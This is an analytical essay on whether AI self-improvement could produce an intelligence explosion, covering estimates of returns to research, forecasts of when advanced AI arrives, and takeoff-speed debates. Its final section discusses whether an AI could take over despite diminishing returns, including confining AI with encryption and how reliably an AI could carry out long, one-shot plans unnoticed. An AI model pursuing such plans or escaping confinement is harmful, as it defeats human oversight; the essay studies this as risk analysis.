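Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, make a larger correction. In their figures, converted from logarithmic growth rates, compute grows about 3.7-fold a year, research labour 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. They give compute two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third, so total research input grows about 3.2-fold a year and *r* is about 0.96. But if compute stops growing, only labour's third still counts, so the effective value of *r* is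 a third of 0.96, or 0.32, far below the threshold of 1.

The weight they give compute is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models, and a company that spends efficiently will spend on each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes. However, this reasoning is valid only for small changes from the present mix. The effect of a thousandfold increase in labour would depend on the elasticity of substitution.

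There is no usable estimate of that elasticity. Whitfill and Wu tried to infer it from how laboratories changed their mix of labour and compute as relative prices changed. As the previous section explained, the answer reverses depending on whether one counts chips or frontier-scale experiments. Whitfill and Wu call these findings inconclusive in a paper they wrote with Cunningham and others.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so researchers can learn a good deal from small experiments. But Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large models. The figures of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models come from this finding.

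These two findings are compatible. OpenAI was predicting how a method it already had would perform with more compute. It is harder to discover a new method whose advantage appears only in large models, because a small experiment may show no advantage. If most future improvements are of that kind, a fixed stock of chips will slow research severely. But another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers looked for methods suited to large models because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed supply they would have looked for different methods, though the record doesn't show whether they would have found them.

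### The case for steep diminishing returns

Economists have evidence of diminishing returns in a much wider range of research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied research productivity across industries, including agriculture and semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that steady progress requires ever more research. Epoch AI reports that the paper's figures give an *r* of about 0.32 for the whole American economy, and that its own replication gave 0.25. At those values, doubling productivity requires about nine and sixteen times as much cumulative research, respectively.

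If AI research is like the rest of the economy, both 0.7 and 1.5 are too high. The usual reply is that software is different, and every software estimate in the first table is well above 0.32. A more basic reply is that ideas get harder to find at any ordinary value of *r*, including values high enough to produce an explosion. An explosion only requires the number of AI researchers to grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

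Semiconductors are a standard example of an industry in which progress takes more and more researchers. Yet Eth and Davidson report that earlier work by Davidson put *r* at about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. They think these figures may be somewhat too high, but even if the true values are half as large, *r* stayed far above 1 while chip research became steadily harder.

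Defenders of steep diminishing returns can still argue that AI is a young field whose returns will decline as it matures. Eth and Davidson agree that *r* must eventually fall to zero as software approaches physical limits, but they don't know how fast. The economy-wide figures are evidence about the investment curve for research in general. They are a reason to expect a lower *r* for AI than its recent history suggests, but they can't show whether *r* will be 0.7 or 1.5 when AI takes over the research.

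Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* relies partly on a different observation, that exponentially better hardware has produced only linear gains in chess and other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues find a similar pattern in language models. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score, rise roughly linearly as compute grows exponentially, by about 4.5 points per doubling of compute.

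Thorstad is right about the pattern, but it doesn't settle whether progress can accelerate. Elo ratings also rise by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of compute, yet Epoch AI still found an *r* of 0.83 for chess, because it measured progress in equivalent compute rather than in points. Similarly, a 4.5-point gain by a language model might make AI researchers twice as productive or hardly more productive, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Thorstad's evidence therefore concerns the investment curve, but his conclusion also depends on a claim about the reinvestment curve. To test that claim, we need to know how much each additional point contributes to research.

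### How much each gain adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large that contribution would have to be. They assume that the return to research is 1 and that a doubling of software efficiency adds as many ECI points as a doubling of compute, about 4.5. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

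They then compare this threshold with progress so far. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. Anthropic staff surveyed for the release of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. This is below the threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not sustaining its own acceleration over that period.

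The calculation is useful mainly for showing how the conclusion depends on *r*. The threshold rises to about 22% per point if *r* is 0.7 and falls to about 10% if *r* is 1.5. If *r* is 2.1, the value implied by the fastest estimate of software progress, the threshold is 7%. The 9% figure would then be above the threshold, and the conclusion would reverse.

The 9% is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think staff very likely overstated their gains, and technical workers in a separate survey reported becoming only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, or 2% to 4% per point over 16 points. Research output also rises by less than staff productivity, because research needs compute too. If labour has a third of the weight, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises research output by only about 3% per point.

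The 9% figure could also be too low for the latest models, because it is an average and they may be contributing much more per point than earlier models did. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the contribution per point is probably increasing, and that their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" and as a first draft in a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

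This is the most direct attempt to measure the reinvestment curve, but it can't be used to determine whether *r* is 0.7 or 1.5, because it takes *r* as an input.

The futurist Ramez Naam gave a more pessimistic estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026, calculating that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The 3% figure above, which allows for compute, is about a fifth of the 15% threshold, so it implies a loop about 5 times too weak, at the low end of his range. This agreement is loose because it depends on a rough guess about labour's weight.

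Naam also relies on OpenAI's data about research tasks. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay on the blog that published his article, he takes the data to mean that AI can still automate only short parts of the research process. He also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. The task data show where AI currently is on the reinvestment curve, but not how steep the curve is, because *r* describes what a given amount of research achieves, whoever does it. If AI can do only short tasks today, the loop is currently weak at any value of *r*.

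According to the same essay, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has taken more resources than the last. They estimated a model of AI improving itself and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find, but, like Bloom's evidence, it doesn't settle whether *r* is above 1. The rise in resources per unit also depends on the unit, since the trend for an index like the ECI is constructed so that each point takes exponentially more compute.

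### Evidence from inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its own model, Claude, carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above the level where AI collaborates with people, and none was fully autonomous.

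Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its July work records, which it grouped into several hundred types, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Using Claude for both steps makes the index easy to repeat, but any bias in how Claude judges its own contribution also biases the result.

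The share of tasks that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If those tasks used to take 26% of staff time and now took none, and nothing else changed, staff could do about 1.35 times as much work as before. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up tasks that it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people still supervise. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. The index measures who does the research, so it is relevant to the reinvestment curve. It doesn't measure *r*, because it could reach 100% whether *r* was 0.7 or 1.5.

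The pace of progress is closer to what we want to know. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that METR published an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, after its staff had spent three months inside the company. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes the main finding, which is that as of October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

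A few days earlier, Anthropic had said in the filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This wording implies that the company did not think it had met the definition yet.

The METR finding is newer than Naam's article and counts against his claim that there was no acceleration, at least for one company. But outsiders can't check it, because METR used Anthropic's internal capability index rather than the public ECI, and Anthropic redacted much of the data. *Iron Makes Iron* also reports an objection that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster than its capabilities. The critics named in the paper work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete with Anthropic, though they were speaking for themselves, not their employers.

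METR partly answered this objection. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as saying it could confidently determine that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. That doesn't rule out growth in the compute used for experiments or for running AI researchers, which could also speed up progress. METR also presents the 80% as only a guess.

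Even if the doubling is real and AI caused all of it, we can't infer *r* from it. The value of *r* determines whether progress would then speed up or slow down if other inputs stayed fixed. Anthropic's other inputs are growing quickly, so we can't tell from its record which would happen.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the general point with a model that has a threshold much like Yudkowsky's *k*. In the model, the feedback loop can begin to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast even when the loop isn't amplifying itself. A laboratory could therefore double its pace even though its loop is about to fade.

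Future progress depends partly on how many easy improvements AI has left to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that AI agents do best where they can test ideas quickly and at low cost, for example by changing prompts or the software around a model. They expect agents to have more trouble with a model's initial training, where testing a change takes a lot of time and money. If so, agents could quickly run out of easy improvements and then make slower progress.

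Patel expects AI research to follow the same pattern as mathematics, where he thinks AI advanced suddenly by persistently working through many accessible problems. Patel, Cunningham and Shetty all think AI is good at finding easy improvements. They disagree about how many easy improvements there are and whether finding them makes the hard ones easier. One year of faster progress is consistent with either view.

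There is much less evidence about the power curve. Scores, automation levels and research speed don't measure how much influence over the world a more capable AI would have. The closest thing to a measurement is a survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These figures probably reflect how slowly firms adopt new tools as well as what AI can do, and they concern ordinary businesses using AI with human staff. They are weak evidence about what a much more capable system could achieve on its own, and they can't be used to determine whether *r* is 0.7 or 1.5.

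## How much do the returns change forecasts of when advanced AI arrives?

Not knowing *r* matters less for forecasting the arrival date than for forecasting takeoff. The arrival date depends mainly on the investment curve, and forecasters can already see its results in the speed of recent progress. The reinvestment curve affects the arrival date only to the extent that AI is already speeding up research.

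Suppose software must become 100 times as efficient before AI can do the work of human AI researchers, and cumulative research input triples every year. Without help from AI, this takes 2.8 years if *r* is 1.5, 4.2 years if it is 1, and 6 years if it is 0.7. But this range overstates forecasters' uncertainty about the date. If they discover that past research input grew faster than they thought, they will lower their estimate of *r*, but the rate at which software improved will be the same. Extending that rate gives the same date as before, provided that input keeps growing as it has.

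It matters more that nobody is sure how fast software has been improving. At 1.5-fold a year, the lowest of the published estimates, a hundredfold gain takes more than eleven years. At tenfold, the highest, it takes two. (Those two estimates measure different kinds of progress, so part of the gap is a matter of definition.)

### Partial automation before the arrival date

Now suppose that the arrival date would be 60 months away without any help from AI. If human effort and compute stay constant, the remaining research amounts to 60 months of work at today's pace. With an average speed-up of 1.2×, it takes 50 months. With an average of 2×, it takes 30. The savings are much smaller if research effort was going to grow anyway:

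| Speed-up from AI | Months saved if other effort is constant | Months saved if other effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 10 | 2 |
| 2× | 30 | 7.5 |

When research effort triples every year, about two thirds of all the research happens in the final year. Doubling the pace throughout would bring advanced AI only about 7.5 months sooner, because effort doubles in that time anyway. This holds at any value of *r*.

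A speed-up that keeps growing saves more time. If AI doesn't speed up research at first but multiplies its pace by a further 1.5 each year, the arrival date comes about 14 months sooner, and by then research is going nearly five times as fast as it would without AI. Strong returns to reinvestment would make the speed-up grow faster still, so they can bring the date forward, though in this example by a year or so rather than decades.

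### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

The investment curve could move the date much further if additional compute improved AI less than it used to. In October 2025, Ord argued that this was happening. Developers had been seeing smaller gains from larger initial training runs, so they had turned to reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to reason longer before answering. Ord thought this method used compute very inefficiently.

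Ord's evidence came from charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. Letting o1 use 100 times as much compute to answer questions raised its score on a mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A jump between GPT generations used to take 100 times as much initial training. Ord combined the rate from the charts with other estimates and calculated that a gain of that size would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

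The early gains were still cheap because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the cost of training. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 might have raised the total cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of initial training. But once the two kinds of training cost the same, as xAI's figures suggested they did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Another millionfold increase would require five data centres of the same size for every chip in xAI's data centre. Ord concluded that most further gains would have to come from running models for longer on each task, which raises the cost of every use. He expected this to lengthen timelines.

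Some critics denied that the returns to initial training had fallen. The usual evidence for a fall is that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, but it used only about 10 to 15 times as much compute as GPT-4. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. One critic pointed out that GPT-4.5 also scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on a test of software repair. Ord replied that OpenAI had barely promoted the model and soon shelved it. He added that a model can keep getting better at predicting text without becoming more useful. For example, if developers kept adding nursery rhymes to the training data, the model would mainly get better at nursery rhymes.

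Other critics expected researchers to find more efficient methods of reinforcement learning. Ord's defenders answered that nobody can schedule a discovery. This is a fair objection to counting on one particular breakthrough, but software progress has always come from unscheduled discoveries, and a forecast that extends its past rate already assumes more of them. Ord's figures describe the gains from compute with the methods of 2025, so they are stronger evidence about cost than about when advanced AI will arrive.

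### Why METR's trend can continue while returns diminish

METR tests AI agents on software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, and faster since 2024. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 months, and Eli Lifland estimated every 4.5 months.

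This trend is consistent with diminishing returns because the inputs are growing exponentially too. Forecasters often combine compute and software into *effective compute*, the amount of compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that software efficiency is growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute is growing 13-fold. If horizons double every four months, each doubling takes about 2.35 times as much effective compute. Over two years, effective compute grows 169-fold while the horizon grows 64-fold. Each extra hour of horizon therefore takes more effective compute than the last, even though the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

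Time horizons would grow more slowly if the inputs did. If effective compute grew only 3.6-fold a year, horizons would take eight months to double instead of four. Their growth would also slow if compute kept growing but each increase lengthened horizons by less, as Ord expects. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had a similar worry. He thought the faster trend since 2024 probably came from the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, and that it would slow once reinforcement learning made up most of the cost of training. A few months later, newly tested models were still on the fast trend, and he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. This is evidence against an immediate slowdown, but only weak evidence about what happens after reinforcement learning becomes expensive.

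The forecast also depends on how long a horizon advanced AI would need, which nobody knows. Kokotajlo has wondered whether an AI system could replace a company's programmers once its 80% horizon reached a month, or whether it would need a horizon of a hundred years. If the horizon doubles every four months, growing from a month to a hundred years would take almost three and a half years.

### How forecasting models use the returns

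Davidson built the feedback from AI to AI research into an earlier forecast. In his framework, set out in the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, more effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, which attracts investment, makes chips cheaper and improves algorithms. These all increase effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the early part of the loop with a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of building a new AI system, followed by assistants that do 2%, 5% and 50%. Davidson used a comparison with the human brain to estimate how much effective compute full automation would require.

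With the values Davidson chose, his model gave a date of 2040 for AI that can do almost everything. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s with more recent data, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected. The new data moved the forecast by around ten years without any change to the assumption about whether AI research would accelerate after automation.

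The AI Futures Project corrected its treatment of returns. The model behind its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. With diminishing returns, a permanent doubling gives only a temporary burst of faster growth and then a fixed lead, like the 7.5 months in the table. The new model allows for this, and with central values for every input, it moved the forecast date of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031.

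That is a five-year delay, but the returns explain only part of it. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years to AI's help having less effect before that date. That reflects both the correction for diminishing returns and a lower estimate of how much AI helps, partly because the old model had a bug. The other three years come from slower growth in compute and staff, counting the compute that experiments need, and new estimates of various inputs, about a year each.

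The new model's assumption about how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before matters far more than any of these. Kwa reports that changing this number alone could move the forecast for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The number is a different measure of returns from *r* because it describes how effective compute translates into the ability to do longer tasks. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to settle its value.

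He therefore built a simpler model that leaves out time horizons and has 8 parameters instead of 33. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032. His analysis of what moves that date is the most direct published test of how much the returns matter. When he sets diminishing returns to software research near the steep end of his range, the median moves only to 2034. The date is about as sensitive to a second assumption, which is how much more capable AI must become to automate each further share of the work. The median moves past 2036 only if both assumptions are unfavourable.

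"Steep" in this analysis is fairly mild. Kwa sets his parameter for the difficulty of software progress to 0.9 in that test, which corresponds to an *r* of about 1, and his values of *r* range from roughly 0.8 to 3.3. He never tries 0.7, let alone the 0.32 that economists estimate for the whole American economy. He also wrote the model in about 15 hours and describes its inputs as educated guesses. The two-year delay therefore shows that the date moves little within the range he considers plausible, but it could move further outside that range.

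Kwa also found that labour's weight in research hardly affected the date. Ho and Whitfill found that, with the number of chips fixed, changing this weight could lower *r* from almost 1 to about a third. The results differ because Kwa lets compute keep growing, so it doesn't matter much whether labour or compute contributes more to research. This is a good reason not to apply a conclusion about takeoff to the arrival date.

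The AI Futures Project has since moved away from relying on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo thinks uplift is now 2×, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that AI will be able to replace the programmers when uplift reaches 20×. On these estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so AI would reach that point in spring 2028.

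The result depends heavily on the starting values. If uplift is only 1.04×, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives spring 2030. If uplift is 2× but the part above 1 doubles every ten months, the date is early 2030. Uplift and its growth rate are both hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on each task is a poor guide to how much faster they work.

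Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also forecast from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share assumptions about how fast compute and software will grow, and he chose the inputs for all three.

### Forecasts of different things

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for a different milestone, AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050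 for its expert panel and 2047 for people with strong forecasting records.

An automated coder is a much lower threshold than that, so some of the twenty-year gap comes from definitions. The AI Futures Project also forecasts a threshold closer to the institute's, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this was less than two and a half years away, so before spring 2029. For him, the harder threshold adds about a year, so the other twenty or so years of the gap are real disagreement.

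The forecasts' different assumptions explain little of the remaining gap. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which makes their dates earlier. But the institute's medians also leave out the possibility that such AI doesn't arrive this century, which its typical expert considers about 20% likely. Including that possibility would make the institute's dates later and widen the gap.

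Changing the definition moves Kokotajlo's forecast by only a year because he expects a fast takeoff. Someone who expects a slow takeoff could consistently agree with him about coding in 2028 and with the institute's experts about 2050. The returns to reinvestment therefore greatly affect any forecast with a threshold well beyond the automation of AI research, although they only modestly affect when that automation happens.

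The wording of a question can also move forecast dates by more than any plausible change in *r*. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. Machines that outperform humans at every task could presumably automate nearly every occupation, so much of the 69-year difference probably reflects how people respond to the wording.

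### Does a slower takeoff mean earlier effects?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2018 post that people who expect a slow takeoff should expect AI to matter sooner. The post revived some of Hanson's arguments for gradual change, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If takeoff is slow, Christiano said, merely very powerful AI will transform the economy before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI. He proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

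In a 2021 reply, Yudkowsky objected that Christiano was implicitly holding the date of superintelligence fixed. If superintelligence arrives in 2040, a ten-year takeoff must begin in 2030 and a one-year takeoff in 2039, so the slower takeoff brings large effects sooner. But if takeoff begins in 2030 in both cases, the slow one reaches superintelligence in 2040 and the fast one in 2031. Yudkowsky thought that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect large effects later, counting from today, because the weak returns that lengthen a takeoff also delay superintelligence.

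The arrival date is related to the returns. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff, because some of the same assumptions affect both. Kokotajlo isn't sure this pattern is correct, since a later arrival would leave more time for compute to accumulate, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

Yudkowsky also denied that slightly weaker AI must have only slightly weaker effects. He again gave the example of chimpanzees, which have brains much like ours but have had almost no effect on the world. He added that regulation could keep useful AI out of much of the economy until AI became powerful enough to get around it. Christiano replied that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large speed-up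 in programming well before anything more dramatic.

Coding assistants have largely developed as Christiano predicted. The AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. These sales support his claim that companies can sell useful intermediate systems, but they are far smaller than a doubling of world output in four years. They also don't refute Yudkowsky, who accepted that useful precursors would exist and doubted only that they would transform the economy first.

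The disagreement affects what we can infer from today's economy. Christiano's view implies that the lack of an economic boom is some evidence that the most dramatic changes are still years away, while Yudkowsky's implies that it is hardly evidence at all. Christiano gave about a 30% chance that his own test, which concerns the growth of the world economy, would fail. Even if he is right, a laboratory could automate its own research before the boom began.

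## Would advanced AI be dangerous even if returns diminish steeply?

Some people think steeply diminishing returns would make advanced AI harmless, whenever it arrives. The political writer Curtis Yarvin holds about the strongest version of this view in *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, where he claims that AI poses no risk at all. He thinks the cleverest living people are already near the top of the curve of returns to intelligence, so even an infinitely intelligent machine could not take over the world, though it would be much more useful than they are.

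This is a claim about the power curve, and Yarvin has two arguments for it. One is that people's psychology limits what an AI system can make them do, because it can influence them only through messages they are willing to act on. A system administrator who finds a strange instruction in a server log, for example, will ignore it, however cleverly an AI worded it.

Yarvin's other argument is that intelligence can't fully make up for missing information. He uses the physicist Richard Feynman's puzzle about the length of the Emperor of China's nose, which nobody has ever seen. A brilliant AI might guess better than any person by studying DNA evidence and portraits of the emperor's relatives, but the emperor's doctor would get a more accurate answer with calipers. Yarvin concludes that intelligence only finds patterns, and that few patterns remain for anything smarter than a very smart human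 to find.

Both limits are real, but neither argument shows that people are already close to them. Readers replied under the essay that humanity went thousands of years without the logarithm, and that a serious flaw called Log4Shell sat for years in public code running on millions of computers. Finding either one required no new measurements. The administrator does act on emails from his boss, so fraudsters forge them.

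MrFailSauce, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, defends a similar view with better examples. Weather forecasts are limited mostly by sparse measurements of the atmosphere, so a superhuman forecaster might only refine a 70% chance of rain to 70.234%. Some problems also get exponentially harder as they grow, so doubling the computing power lets a machine solve a problem only one element larger. He infers that strong enough encryption could confine any AI until the end of the universe. The encryption itself may hold that long, but intruders usually look for a mistake in the surrounding software or a careless employee instead of trying to break the mathematics.

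### The insurance example

A LessWrong writer tried to quantify the power curve by asking how much money better predictions would earn. Suppose an insurer sells a policy that pays out $1 million after an accident, and the customer will pay at most $100,000 for it. If the insurer is rightly 90% confident that no accident will happen, it expects to pay out $100,000 and breaks even. At 99% confidence, it expects to pay out $10,000 and make $90,000. Each further tenfold cut in error adds a tenth as much profit as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% adds $9,000 and going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds $900.

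The arithmetic is right, but the ceiling comes from the price of the policy, since the insurer can't make more than the $100,000 that the customer pays. Suppose the insurer has plenty of customers and can afford $1 million of expected payouts in total. At 99% confidence it can sell 100 policies and make $9 million. At 99.9% it can sell 1,000 and make $99 million, and at 99.99% it can sell 10,000 and make $999 million. Each tenfold cut in error earns ten times as much as the one before. So the same improvement in prediction that has sharply diminishing returns on a single policy has sharply increasing returns when it lets the insurer sell more policies.

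### Long plans

Accuracy also becomes more valuable when a task has many steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate this effect for a plan that fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a plan of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. The plan has a 50% chance of success when *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*, which is about 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable and 693 if each is 99.9% reliable. The table compares this with the insurance example.

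| Accuracy | Extra profit on one policy | Longest plan with even odds | Longest plan with 99% odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 7 steps | None |
| 99% | $90,000 | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | $9,000 | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | $900 | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

The last column matters for danger because some plans allow only one attempt. An AI system that is 99.9% reliable at each step has a 50% chance of completing a plan of nearly 700 steps, but a 99% chance only if the plan has ten steps or fewer. If failed attempts have no consequences, the system can keep trying plans that will probably fail. A plan with a 1% chance of working will work at least once in 100 independent attempts about 63% of the time. So the harm a system can do at a given level of reliability depends a lot on whether people notice the failures and respond.

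The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the system never corrects a mistake. A system that corrected nine out of ten of its errors in time could carry out plans about ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues found that reliability was not constant either. They gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, told them which words to look up, and asked them to keep a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect at the first step, but even the best of those answering without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. When the researchers planted more wrong answers in the conversation history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Larger models still had this problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. In a separate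 test of how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell geometrically with the number of steps, as the formula predicts. In the other eight, models tended to stay accurate up to some length and then fail abruptly. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an AI agent's chance of failing might be roughly constant for each minute the task would take a human. He later concluded that this chance falls as the task goes on.

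*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data can't establish whether an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task. If some tasks are much harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early and the remaining runs are mostly on easy tasks, so the failure rate appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. Running the same agent on the same task several times can help distinguish this effect from a real fall. When Zhao did this with METR's data, the results for five frontier models in an older release suggested that the failure rate doesn't fall, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify. The results from a newer release depended on how METR had obtained its figures for how long the tasks take humans.

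METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives a more practical reason for caution. The tasks models could do with 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those they could do half the time. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, they would be only about three times shorter. METR had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with any confidence, so the last column of the table is not a forecast.

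The calculation also leaves out how much compute it takes to make a system more reliable. If cutting errors tenfold takes ten times as much compute, the length of a feasible plan grows in proportion to compute. If it takes a thousand times as much, the same gain in length may be impractical. The argument from long plans is therefore a good reply to Yarvin, whose case depends on a flat power curve, but a poor one to someone who thinks the investment curve is flat.

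### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and similarly, if intelligence became abundant, something else would be the limiting factor.

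He lists five candidates. Processes in the outside world take time, since cells need time to grow and each experiment may have to wait for the last. Data may be scarce, as in particle physics, where researchers have too few accelerator results to choose between their many theories. Some systems are so chaotic that an enormous increase in computing power would let researchers predict them only slightly further ahead. People impose limits through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Finally, physical laws limit things like how many transistors fit on a chip.

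Most of these limits loosen with time. Intelligent researchers can build a bigger accelerator, find a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, or improve the system of clinical trials. Amodei therefore rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

Amodei estimates that biologists discover perhaps one major new tool or technique a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks enough talented researchers could make them at least ten times as fast. His main example, CRISPR, contradicts Yarvin's claim that few patterns are left. Scientists knew from the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, largely because nobody made the connection. However, one well-chosen case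 doesn't show how many similar discoveries are waiting. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) gives more weight than he does to human imperfections and to existing institutions and laws.

Amodei believes in diminishing returns. He expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will change the world less than many people imagine because other things will become scarce. Yet in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he asks what a national security adviser should make of a hypothetical 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and working at least ten times as fast as everyone else. He thinks a competent report might call them the most serious national security threat in a century, or ever.

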